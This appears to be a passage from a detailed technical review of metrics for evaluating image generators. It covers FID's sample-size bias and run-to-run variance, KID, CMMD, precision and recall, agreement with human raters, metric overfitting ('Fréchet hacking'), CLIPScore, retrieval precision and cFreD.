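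In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary FIDs for seven ImageNet generators with corrected estimates from 300,000 images. The ordinary FIDs were off by an average of 0.63 points with 50,000 images and 3.59 points with 10,000. The same model would therefore score about three points worse with 10,000 images than with 50,000.

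Using the same number of images for every model removes most of this problem, but not all. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed that the error is roughly K/N, where N is the number of images and K depends on the generator. They trained two GANs with identical designs and found that which one scored better depended on N. They concluded that no comparison at a fixed N is reliable.

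Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic for many comparisons. At 50,000 images, the error had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points across their seven generators, so it would mostly cancel out when comparing them. It could still reverse the ranking of two generators whose scores were a few hundredths of a point apart. Larger reversals are also possible in principle, since *Demystifying MMD GANs* includes an artificial case in which even 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong order.

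Chong and Forsyth's correction, FID∞, calculates FID for several sample sizes and extends the trend to an infinite number of images. Suppose a model's true FID is 5 and its errors equal the averages reported by Chen and colleagues. The model would score 8.59 with 10,000 images and 6.72 with 20,000. Doubling the number of images roughly halves the error, so doubling the second score and subtracting the first removes most of it: 2 × 6.72 − 8.59 = 4.85.

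Chen and colleagues developed more accurate corrections. One reduced the average error at 50,000 images to 0.08 points, compared with 0.14 for FID∞, but its error at 10,000 images was over 100 points. Another had an error of 0.14 at 10,000 images. Any of these corrections can be calculated in about two seconds or less, so there is little reason to report the uncorrected score alone.

Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced, avoids the bias altogether. It uses the same Inception embeddings but compares them in pairs. For two embeddings x and y, the similarity is k(x, y) = (x·y/2,048 + 1)³, where x·y multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. KID is then:

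KID = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

The averages leave out each image's comparison with itself. If the two sets come from the same distribution, pairs within a set are on average no more similar than pairs across the sets, so the total averages zero. Individual estimates can fall slightly below zero, so chance errors cancel out over repeated samples instead of always raising the score. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was already close to zero with 2,000 images.

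KID doesn't assume Gaussian embeddings, and its cubic formula also compares how lopsided the distributions are. It still misses some differences, because if each image is represented by one number x, the formula compares only the averages of x, x² and x³. The two-cluster example matches the real data on all three, so its KID would also be 0. Chong and Forsyth suggest that researchers rarely adopted KID because its estimates vary more from sample to sample.

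### Separating fidelity from diversity

FID and KID each combine fidelity and diversity in one number, so they can hide differences between models. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) cites a case in which two models had similar FIDs but visibly different strengths. Precision and recall measure fidelity and diversity separately.

The usual version of precision and recall comes from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019). It places a sphere around each real image's embedding that reaches its kth nearest real neighbour, where k is a small number the researcher chooses. Together, the spheres approximate the region that real images occupy. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside this region. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated images. If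 the reference set is half cats and half dogs, and a model draws only convincing cats, precision will be close to 1 and recall about 0.5.

A single generated image far from all the others can distort recall. Its nearest neighbour is distant, so its sphere is huge and may contain many real images that the model can't produce. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* proposed a replacement called coverage, which draws spheres only around real images and counts how many contain at least one generated image.

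Precision and recall also largely ignore how often each kind of image appears. Suppose the model now draws 99% cats and 1% dogs. With enough images, both scores could still be close to 1, because every generated image is plausible and every kind of real image has a generated counterpart. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) notes that two entirely different distributions can score 1 on both if they occupy the same region. *The Fault in Our Metrics* tested diversity metrics based on such spheres with real images in place of generated ones. Adding more real images should have improved the scores, since a larger sample represents the full variety better, but it didn't.

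*Position* (2025) collected sanity checks for fidelity and diversity metrics and set exact conditions for passing each one. Every metric failed many of them. A recall of 0.5 can still help a developer notice that a model never draws dogs, but small differences in these scores are weak evidence that one model's images are more varied than another's.

### How much FID changes when the same model is retrained

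Even after correcting for sample size, FID depends partly on chance in training. Developers start a network from random weights and train it on images in random order, so repeating the same recipe produces a different network with a different FID. Papers often report the variation among several batches of images from one network, which doesn't measure how much the score would change after retraining.

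Dufour and colleagues measured both kinds of variation with several hundred SiT networks, which generate images from random noise. They trained 25 copies of one version on ImageNet, changing only the random seeds, and calculated FID for ten batches of 50,000 images from each copy. The copies' average FIDs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Batches from the same copy had a standard deviation of only 0.14, so retraining moved FID 3.2 times as much as resampling.

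SiT training also adds fresh random noise to the images at every step. When only this noise varied, the spread between copies was 77% of the full amount. It was 67% when only the starting weights varied and 51% when only the order of the images did. Fixing all three almost eliminated the spread.

Longer training and larger networks did not reliably reduce the variation between copies relative to their average FID. Across four network sizes and many stages of training, the standard deviation ranged from 0.74% to 2.06% of that average, with a median of 1.3%. For the largest network, the luckiest copy reached the unluckiest copy's final FID in half the training. A developer comparing the two could easily mistake luck for a method that doubles training speed.

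Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive, but larger gaps can be inconclusive too. The 1.3% figure is the standard deviation for one trained network, while the standard deviation of the difference between two networks is about 1.8%. Two copies of the same model would therefore differ by more than 1.3% nearly half the time. Luck alone would produce a gap of about 3.6% or more in one comparison in 20. This fits another passage in *The FID Lottery*, which says that gains below 3–4% need confirmation from several training runs.

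Heusel and colleagues trained DCGAN, an early image generator, on CIFAR-10 and reported a best FID of 36.9 with their new training method and 37.7 with the standard one. The 2.1% gap exceeds the 1.3% threshold. But if DCGAN's scores vary as much as SiT's, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 2.1% about a quarter of the time, so these two scores alone are weak evidence of an improvement. On celebrity faces, the scores were 12.5 and 21.4, a 42% gap that variation between runs could hardly explain.

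The threshold is only a rough guide for other models, since Dufour and colleagues studied one type of network on one dataset. Even for SiT, the variation fell to 0.67% when they tuned the guidance scale separately for each copy and batch. Developers can estimate the uncertainty for their own model by training it several times. With N training runs and a standard deviation of 1.3%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.013 × FID/√N. For a model with an FID of 15, that is ±0.38 after one run, which is larger than the gaps of 0.1 that Dufour and colleagues say routinely separate published methods. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take about 15 runs.

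## Do lower Fréchet scores mean images that people find better?

A large drop in FID usually goes with images that look more realistic, but a small drop often doesn't. FID is also unreliable for comparing different kinds of generator. The HYPE test of 2019 covered too few models to settle the question, but a later study repeated it on a much larger scale.

### The largest test against human judgment

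Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested 41 image generators, each trained on one of four datasets: CIFAR-10 (13 models), ImageNet (11), FFHQ face photographs (9) or LSUN-Bedroom photographs (8). More than 1,000 paid participants made 207,000 judgments, labelling single images as real or fake, as in HYPE. The researchers ranked the generators by how often participants were wrong.

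Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, fooled people most often on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom, and did about as well as GANs on FFHQ. FID still often ranked GANs higher.

Stein and colleagues looked for metrics whose correlation with human error rates was at least 0.5 and statistically significant. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric that used Inception embeddings met both conditions. This was a demanding standard for so few models. With the eight bedroom generators, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

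However, most of the disagreement with people disappeared when the researchers used embeddings from DINOv2 instead of Inception in the same Fréchet formula. DINOv2 learned from a large collection of unlabelled images, so its training didn't reduce each picture to the name of an object. Heat maps of the regions that most affected each distance support this explanation. Inception's regions were usually outside the face in face images, and covered a single object in bedrooms. DINOv2's usually covered the overall structure of the image as well as its main objects.

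The study used the settings that gave each generator its lowest FID, which aren't necessarily the ones that make its images most convincing. For example, the GANs ran without truncation, although HYPE had found that truncation made StyleGAN's faces more convincing. At other settings, the GANs' human error rates might therefore have been closer to those of the diffusion models. But the choice of settings doesn't explain why FID disagreed with human judgment, because the FIDs and the human error rates came from the same generators at the same settings.

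A model that made realistic but repetitive images could do well in a real-or-fake test and still deserve a bad FID. Stein and colleagues measured the variety of images within each ImageNet class and found that it didn't explain the disagreement. GigaGAN matched the variety of the training data less closely than most diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID. The researchers also found no sign that participants had mistaken unusual photographs for fakes, a bias that would have unfairly penalised the more varied generators.

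### Changing the formula as well as the network

In 2024, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, in *Rethinking FID*, proposed replacing both parts of FID. Their metric, CMMD, uses CLIP embeddings and compares them in pairs, as KID does. It combines the same three averages, but the similarity of two embeddings x and y is:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/200)

The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. CMMD is the combined result multiplied by 1,000, and lower scores are better.

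CMMD's formula, unlike KID's, gives 0 only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical, apart from sampling error. Jayasumana and colleagues split an artificial bell curve into four groups of points and moved them apart without changing the overall mean or covariance. The Fréchet formula's result stayed at 0, while that of CMMD's formula rose from 0 to 244.9.

They also compared the metrics with human judgment, using Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture in steps. One version ran all 32 steps, and the other stopped after 23 so that its images would be worse. For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters compared images the two versions made from the same random seed. The raters preferred the full version 92.5% of the time and the shortened one 6.9% of the time.

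Raters preferred the full version, but FID was lower for the shortened one (18.42 versus 21.40). KID also ranked the two versions incorrectly, while CMMD matched the raters' preference, with 0.721 for the full version and 0.951 for the shortened one. KID has neither FID's sampling bias nor its Gaussian assumption, so the error more likely comes from the Inception embeddings that both metrics use. The experiment compared only two versions of one model, so it shows that FID can be badly wrong but not how often this happens.

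Jayasumana and colleagues found a similar problem when they distorted images by adding noise to a compressed representation of them. CMMD worsened steadily as they added more, but FID improved over the first few noise levels.

### Why better images can have a worse FID

Like Muse, Stable Diffusion 1.5 can get a worse FID when it takes more steps. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) used it to generate images from the captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with between 15 and 50 steps. More steps raised the preference score from ImageReward but also raised FID.

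To find out why, they split FID into parts. FID is the average squared distance that points move between two fitted bell curves, and a squared distance is the sum of the squared distances along perpendicular directions. If a point moves three units across and four units up, the squared distance is 25, with nine from the horizontal movement and 16 from the vertical.

An Inception embedding has 2,048 perpendicular directions instead of two. If a point x moves to T(x), the part of FID that comes from a direction w is:

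FD(w) = average of (w·(x − T(x)))²

These parts add up to the full FID across all 2,048 directions. Lee and Kim chose the directions so that the first accounted for as much of the total as possible, the second for as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. At 50 steps, FID was 14.6. The first direction accounted for 24% of it and the second for only 3.8%.

A direction in Inception's embedding space has no obvious meaning, so Lee and Kim used CLIP to interpret it. They wrote opposing descriptions for 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each concept, they found the 10% of COCO photographs that best matched each description and calculated the difference between the two groups' average Inception embeddings. They then looked for a combination of these differences that would reproduce the first direction. Its main component was simple composition, and the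 generated images were more simply composed than the COCO photographs.

With more steps, the generated images moved further towards simple compositions. The first direction accounted for 66% of the resulting rise in FID. COCO's scenes often contain many objects, so a clean image of one subject can be a better picture but less like the reference set.

"Simplicity of composition" is an approximate name for this direction, which also reflects concepts such as depth of field. When Lee and Kim measured simplicity of composition separately, it accounted for 39% of the rise in FID. The evidence that more steps improved these images comes from ImageReward, not from human raters. An improvement is plausible, though, because fewer steps introduce more numerical error and the Muse raters strongly preferred the version with more steps.

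The effect also depends on the reference set. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with captions and images from five other collections, and adding steps changed the generated images in a similar way each time. FID worsened on Flickr30K and ImageNet, as it had on COCO. It improved on two sets of face photographs and hardly changed on MJHQ, a collection chosen for its aesthetic quality. Portraits usually have one subject, which may be why the same change brought the generated images closer to the face photographs.

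Developers often accept a faster way of generating images if its FID is no higher than the original method's. These results show that this test is unreliable, since taking fewer steps can lower FID on COCO while making the images worse.

### Why generated images can outscore real photographs

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) calculated an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's training set and its separate validation set of 50,000 photographs. They also tested existing generators in 22 configurations, and 12 of these had a lower FID than the real photographs, with the lowest at 1.01.

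This is possible because FID measures how closely images match the training set's mean and covariance, not how real they look. The validation photographs are a different sample, so their mean and covariance differ slightly from the training set's, partly by chance. Generators learn from the training set, and developers have spent years choosing designs and settings that reduce FID. A generator can therefore match the training set's statistics better than new photographs do, even if many of its images have visible faults.

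People can prefer images with a higher FID. Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 participants, who compared three-by-three grids of images and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity. Some comparisons were between generated images and real validation photographs. The generator that did best in these comparisons had an FID of 0.77, less than half the photographs' 1.68, but participants chose the photographs more often.

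### Training a generator on the distance itself

That generator had such a low FID because Yang and colleagues had trained it to reduce Fréchet distances directly, using a method they call FD-loss. Earlier attempts had not worked well because a reliable distance requires tens of thousands of images, far more than a generator can usually learn from in one training step. FD-loss keeps a running estimate of the mean and covariance over many steps. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 new images, which update the estimate. The program then calculates the distance from the updated estimate and adjusts the generator using only the new images.

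The method works with any network's embeddings, so the researchers started from one generator and trained several versions of it on different distances. They evaluated the versions with six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. For each network, they divided the generated images' distance from the training set by the validation photographs' distance from it. The average of these six ratios is 1 for the validation photographs, and lower is better.

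| Images | FID | Six-network ratio | CLIP ratio alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generator before FD-loss | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Trained on Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| Trained on SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| Trained on Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception produced an excellent FID but improved the six-network ratio only modestly. Training on SigLIP2, a network that learned from captioned images, more than doubled FID but cut the ratio by over half. In the sample images, Yang and colleagues saw better object structure with SigLIP2 and the other newer networks than with Inception. If they are right, a developer who chose between the versions by FID would have picked the worse one.

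However, the six-network ratio isn't a neutral way to compare the Inception and SigLIP2 versions, because it includes both of the networks used to train them, and CLIP, which learned from captioned images much as SigLIP2 did. Without those three, the SigLIP2 version is still ahead, but only slightly, with an average ratio of 5.35 across ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE, compared with 5.76 for the Inception version.

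Human voters preferred the generators trained with FD-loss to the same generators before that training. This is good evidence that training on several Fréchet distances can improve images. But it doesn't establish that SigLIP2 alone is a better target than Inception alone, because all the trained generators in that study used Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE together.

Yang and colleagues read too much into a ratio of 2 when they describe it as meaning that generated images are "perceptually twice as far" from the training set as the validation photographs are. A Fréchet distance is a squared distance, so doubling the distance between two means would multiply that part of the score by four. The human study also didn't test whether images with double the ratio look twice as bad to people.

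### Lowering the distance by damaging the images

FD-loss can also lower FID while making images worse. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained the same generator to improve both FID and the Inception Score, with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.09, and the Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and their six-network ratio rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

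Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD*. In their simplest demonstration, they left the generator unchanged and looked for a single noise pattern that would reduce FID when added to its images. The pattern they found made the images visibly noisy but cut FID by 23%, from 3.31 to 2.56.

Ordinary training can have a similar result. Gao and colleagues trained another generator to reduce the Fréchet distance measured with Inception. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%, so a developer who checked only FID would have seen only the improvement.

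Training on more networks gives the generator fewer ways to do this, but it can still learn to make errors that none of them detects. Gao and colleagues therefore added a network that keeps changing during training. It learns to increase the measured distance between real and generated images, while the generator learns to reduce it. They rescale the network's embeddings using those of the real images, so that it can't increase the distance just by making all its numbers larger. On two generators, their method improved the average ratios over three and six networks by 32% to 41% compared with FD-loss. These are still Fréchet scores, so they are weaker evidence of better images than human ratings would be.

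### What FID is still useful for

FID is more reliable for coarse comparisons, such as checking whether a model has improved substantially during training. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) showed 20 people 720 real faces and 720 faces from one GAN, each for 0.35 seconds. The generated faces came from 24 stages of training, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. The odds that people called a generated face real fell by about 27% with each additional point of FID.

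The design made agreement between FID and the raters more likely, because Nierula and colleagues kept only stages at which FID had reached a new low. If the images had improved while FID got worse, the experiment would have missed it. The raters also disagreed with one another more about the better images, and Krippendorff's alpha across all images was only 0.301. The study is therefore a weak test of whether small FID differences between good models match human judgment.

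Nierula and colleagues argue that FID misses small but noticeable faults, such as badly drawn glasses and unnatural skin. Their evidence is that some faces from low-FID stages looked fake and some from high-FID stages looked real. But FID can't score single images, and a generator can make an occasional bad face while doing well on average. These mismatches therefore don't show that FID misses badly drawn glasses when they are common throughout a set.

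FID can also detect a lack of variety that people would miss when rating one image at a time. In Lee and Kim's experiment, the second most important direction mainly reflected brightness, weather and whether a scene was indoors or outdoors. The generated images had about the same average as COCO in this direction but only 56% of the variance, so they covered a narrower range of lighting and settings. But this direction accounted for only 3.8% of FID, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the problem from the total.

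Stein and colleagues found a clearer case with DiT, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. A high guidance scale made its images more convincing to people but reduced the variety within each class. The Fréchet distance with DINOv2 embeddings was worse at the high setting, which went against the raters' judgments but correctly reflected the loss of variety. The high-guidance version still scored very well overall, and the researchers concluded that the distance gives more weight to fidelity than to diversity.

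This sensitivity to variety makes FID useful for detecting collapse, in which a generator starts producing only a few kinds of image. Suppose a generator of cats and dogs stops drawing dogs. Ratings of individual images may stay high, but the mean of the embeddings will move towards cats and their variance will probably shrink, so FID will rise. Developers can calculate FID at every stage of training and investigate a sudden increase before paying for human ratings. FID won't detect every case, since a set can lose some kinds of image without changing the mean or covariance of its embeddings.

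People can judge diversity directly if they see sets of images. In *RA-ClipScore*, Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) showed 29 participants nine real photographs of one type of object, such as a burrito or a school bus, together with nine images from each of two generators. Participants chose the generated set whose diversity was closer to that of the photographs. Each participant did this for 20 ImageNet classes, which gave 580 choices across all participants, and the participants agreed 72.9% of the time.

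For each class, Lu and colleagues compared the majority's choice with the generator that scored better on each metric. The correlation was 0.50 for FID, 0.60 for KID and 0.29 for both recall and coverage, even though the last two are supposed to measure diversity. If the majority's choices were evenly split between the two options, a correlation of 0.50 would mean agreement on about 15 of the 20 classes, and 0.29 would mean about 13. A difference of two classes is too small to show that FID is the better measure of diversity.

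The researchers' own metric, R-SaD, matched the majority judgment on every class. It compares where objects appear in real and generated images. For example, it helped reveal that the generator BigGAN consistently drew electric guitars at about 45 degrees, unlike real photographs, where their positions varied more. But Lu and colleagues had also used R-SaD to select classes with clear spatial biases and to decide which generators to compare, so the test was biased towards it. FID was at a disadvantage because they calculated it from only 1,000 images per class, fewer than the 2,048 numbers in each Inception embedding.

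### What a different network repairs

Replacing Inception mainly helps when comparing different types of generator, such as GANs and diffusion models, and the benefit depends on the replacement. Stein and colleagues compared nine networks and found that scores based on DINOv2, MAE and a large version of CLIP matched human judgments much better than scores based on Inception. SwAV, which also learned without labels, and a smaller version of CLIP did relatively poorly. DreamSim did poorly on ImageNet even though it was tuned on human judgments of image similarity.

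The choice of network also mattered more than the formula in that study. With the same network, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance used in KID ranked the generators almost identically. CMMD's formula can detect differences that the Fréchet formula misses, but Stein and colleagues' results suggest that most of the practical benefit comes from better embeddings.

Changing the network doesn't fix an unsuitable reference set. When Lee and Kim repeated their analysis of the 50-step images with DINOv2, simplicity of composition was again the main component of the most important direction, which accounted for 14% of the distance. A developer who wants clean images of single subjects will therefore have trouble using COCO as the standard with either network. This check covered only one set of images, so it doesn't show whether more steps would also worsen the DINOv2 distance.

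A new network also doesn't prevent a generator from getting a good score by copying its training data. Stein and colleagues found that most of their CIFAR-10 generators had reproduced some training images almost exactly. They found no conclusive evidence of copying on the other three datasets, so copying probably doesn't explain DINOv2's success there. Three metrics designed to detect memorisation proved unreliable, and they recommend searching for copied images directly.

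The evidence that DINOv2 distance agrees with human judgment comes from generators that nobody had trained to reduce it. When Yang and colleagues trained for a lower DINOv2 distance, the DINOv2 ratio fell by 79%, from 10.13 to 2.11. The ratio for MAE, which was not used in that training, fell by only 21%, from 13.81 to 10.88, and the Inception ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.91. If DINOv2 replaced Inception as the standard metric and developers began training on it, a low DINOv2 distance would be weaker evidence of better images.

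## Do CLIPScore and retrieval precision show whether an output matches its prompt?

CLIPScore and retrieval precision compare each output with text, whereas FID and similar metrics don't use the prompt and so can't show whether a picture contains what the user asked for. CLIPScore and retrieval precision usually show whether a picture contains the right kinds of object, but they are much worse at detecting errors in counts, positions and which colour belongs to which object. Image models still make many of their mistakes in these areas.

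### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million captioned images, which they gathered from the web using 500,000 search queries. It has two networks, one for images and one for text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used a version whose networks each turn their input into 512 numbers.

The networks train on batches of matching pairs. With four photographs and their four captions, CLIP calculates the similarity of all 16 combinations. Training raises the similarity of the four true pairs and lowers that of the other 12. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each photograph, training reduces this quantity:

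loss = −log(exp(s × cos(v, c)) / sum of exp(s × cos(v, c′)) over every caption c′ in the batch)

Here v is the photograph's embedding, c is the embedding of its true caption and s is a scaling factor. The fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to the true caption, so training is like answering many multiple-choice questions about which caption belongs to which photograph.

CLIPScore uses the trained networks without changing them:

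CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(v, c), 0)

A cosine of 0.30 gives a CLIPScore of 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and found that values usually ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 doesn't mean the picture satisfies 75% of the prompt. Some papers instead multiply the cosine by 100, which would give 30 for the same picture.

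### Why CLIPScore misses counts, positions and word order

During training, CLIP can pick out the caption "a brown dog and a black cat" from a random batch just by detecting a dog and a cat. The batch will rarely include "a black dog and a brown cat", so training does little to teach CLIP which animal is brown. It also does little to teach CLIP the difference between "three apples" and "four apples", or between a cup to the left of a laptop and one to the right.

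Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, say that CLIP's text network behaves "more like a bag-of-words representation". A true bag of words ignores word order, so it would give both sentences about the dog and the cat the same embedding, and any picture would get the same CLIPScore with either sentence. CLIP's text network does receive word order, so the two scores will differ slightly, but far less than if one sentence had mentioned a train instead of a dog.

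CLIPScore also works poorly for long prompts, because CLIP's text network reads at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *GenEval 2*). Text beyond that limit can't affect the score.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tested CLIPScore on 1,200 images, each judged by five people. The paper converted each score to a pass or fail, using a separate threshold for each type of prompt. CLIPScore then agreed with people on 80% of images, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. It did well on prompts that named one object or one colour, but on counting it was 22 points behind a method that used an object detector.

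The 80% figure favours CLIPScore, because Ghosh and colleagues chose both the thresholds and the version of CLIP to maximise agreement on these images. A threshold can also reach high agreement without distinguishing correct images from incorrect ones. The best generator in the study placed objects correctly only 15% of the time, so a threshold that rejected every image it made for position prompts would be right about 85% of the time.

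### Where CLIPScore does agree with people

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions of photographs, and it worked well for that. In one test, experts had graded captions from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). CLIPScore's Kendall correlation with their grades was 0.51, higher than that of any earlier metric in the comparison, even though the others were also given four or five human-written captions.

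CLIPScore's accuracy depended on how different the captions were. When one of two human-written captions was wrong, CLIPScore gave the correct one a higher score 99.3% of the time. This fell to 87.2% when the only error was one swapped noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". When both captions were correct, the higher score matched people's preference 56.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

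Generated images are more like the harder cases, since a modern generator rarely draws something unrelated to the prompt. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIPScore with human ratings item by item on seven collections of generated images, and found Spearman correlations from 0.06 to 0.30. A developer could still use CLIPScore to detect gross failures, such as a bug that pairs images with the wrong prompts, but it is a poor way to choose between two reasonable attempts at the same prompt.

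### When generated images outscore real photographs

CLIPScore also did poorly at ranking whole models. For each of 1,000 COCO captions, Otani and colleagues (2023) had people rate the original photograph and an image from each of four generators on scales from 1 to 5.

| Images | Adherence (people) | Fidelity (people) | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.78 | 4.49 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.35 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
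| Lafite | 3.73 | 1.77 | 0.82 |
| CogView2 | 3.55 | 2.19 | 0.68 |
| GLIDE | 2.96 | 2.56 | 0.68 |

People thought the photographs matched the captions better than Stable Diffusion's images did, but Stable Diffusion had a slightly higher CLIPScore. CogView2 and GLIDE had the same CLIPScore, although their human ratings differed by 0.59 points. Otani and colleagues concluded that CLIPScore was already saturated, meaning it could no longer measure improvement in the best models. One possible reason is that a photograph usually contains things its caption leaves out, while a generated image may show little beyond what the prompt mentions, so CLIP could place the generated image closer to the text.

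In Otani and colleagues' study, Lafite had the highest CLIPScore, but people rated it well below Stable Diffusion for adherence to the prompt and last for fidelity. On two other sets of prompts, its human adherence ratings did not differ significantly from those of GLIDE and CogView2. Lafite was trained with a loss based on CLIP, so it had learned to produce images that CLIP matched closely with their prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 wasn't trained to raise CLIP similarity, but it uses a CLIP text encoder to process prompts, and the study can't show whether this raised its CLIPScore.

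### Retrieval precision

Retrieval precision replaces the raw similarity score with a ranking:

1. Generate an image from a prompt.
2. Add a set of decoys, which are prompts written for other images.
3. Calculate the similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of each prompt.
4. Check whether the true prompt ranks first.
5. Repeat for many images and report the share for which it does.

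A ranking has one advantage over CLIPScore. Some images may have fairly high similarity to almost any sentence, which would raise their CLIPScore but wouldn't help the true prompt rank above the decoys.

The result depends heavily on the decoys. In this invented example, each of four images has three decoys, and the table gives the similarity of the closest one. One version of the test uses unrelated decoys, and the other uses decoys that almost match.

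| True prompt | True prompt's similarity | Closest unrelated decoy | Closest near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brown dog and a black cat | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.32 (colours swapped) |
| Three apples on a plate | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.30 (four apples) |
| A cup to the left of a laptop | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.29 (to the right) |
| A man riding a horse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.25 (standing beside it) |

Retrieval precision is 100% with the unrelated decoys and 50% with the near misses, for the same images and network. With unrelated decoys, a generator could swap the colours of the dog and the cat every time and still get a perfect score. Near misses make the test stricter, but it is fair only if the network can tell the sentences apart. If CLIP barely distinguishes the two colour arrangements, a correct image may fail almost as often as an incorrect one.

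Retrieval precision also depends on the number of decoys. If each decoy independently has a 1% chance of beating the true prompt, the true prompt will rank first 91% of the time against nine decoys (0.99⁹) but only 37% of the time against 99 (0.99⁹⁹). A retrieval precision of 91% therefore means little unless the paper states how many decoys it used and where they came from.

Researchers have used retrieval precision to evaluate text-to-image models since before CLIP existed, when other networks supplied the embeddings. The method can also evaluate captions generated from images. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) used CLIP to rank images by their similarity to a generated caption, then checked whether the caption's own image came first. This rewards specific captions, since "a dog" fits many photographs. Results for the top five and top ten images correlated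 with first-place results at 0.99 and 0.98, so the choice of cut-off hardly affected the comparison.

Text-to-motion generators turn a description such as "a person walks in a circle" into the movements of an animated figure. CLIP learned from still images, so researchers instead use networks trained to match recorded movements with their descriptions. The ranking procedure is the same, but decoys can be a particular problem because many descriptions of movement mean nearly the same thing. If the decoys for "a person walks forward" include "someone strolls ahead", a recording that fits its description may still fail.

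Real recordings therefore don't set an upper limit on retrieval precision. A generator could beat them by producing the most typical movement for each description, without the individual quirks that make a real person's walk harder to match. A generator that shares a text network with the scorer could have a further advantage, because it would receive each description in the form the scorer uses. When generated movements outscore real recordings, the scoring network can match them to their descriptions more easily, but people may not find them more faithful, as Lafite's CLIPScore shows.

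### Adding the prompt to the Fréchet distance

Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, proposed a metric called cFreD that measures fidelity and adherence together. It compares real and generated images separately for each prompt x, then averages the results:

cFreD = average over x of [‖m₁(x) − m₂(x)‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2√(C₁C₂))]

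The formula inside the brackets is the same as FID's, except that m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the mean embeddings of real and generated images for prompt x, and C₁ and C₂ are their covariances given the prompt. A dataset usually has only one real image per prompt, which is too few to calculate a mean and covariance directly, so cFreD estimates them from how image embeddings change with prompt embeddings across the whole dataset, assuming a linear relationship. It embeds images with DINOv2 and text with a CLIP-style network.

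Suppose one number represents each image, −1 for a dog and +1 for a cat, and half the prompts ask for a dog and half for a cat. A generator that always draws the wrong animal produces the same overall mix as the real images, so the ordinary Fréchet distance is 0. But for dog prompts, the real mean is −1 and the generated mean is +1, which gives a squared distance of 4. Cat prompts also give 4, so cFreD is 4.

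Koo and colleagues compared cFreD with human preferences and reported squared correlations of 0.97 for ten sets of images, 0.73 for four models and 0.33 for nine newer models. Squaring a correlation hides its direction, so CLIPScore had a squared correlation of 0.63 on the ten sets even though it ranked 38 of the 45 pairs of sets in the opposite order from people.

The 0.97 result comes from data that look unreliable. The published ranking puts GLIDE above real photographs and Stable Diffusion 2.0 ninth out of ten, but Otani and colleagues' raters rated GLIDE's images much lower than photographs. Mislabelled rows alone wouldn't change the correlation. However, the CLIPScores are also strangely low, at 13 to 16 compared with 31 to 33 in the other two tests. Real COCO photographs got the lowest score, 13.1, although Otani and colleagues' results imply about 30 on the same scale. The images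 and prompts may have been mismatched, which would affect cFreD too.

The test with four models favoured cFreD in two ways. For each prompt, Koo and colleagues used the image people liked most as the reference, so models that produced more of these images were automatically closer to the reference set. They also used the votes from this test to analyse the 1,849 combinations of image and text networks they tried when designing cFreD.

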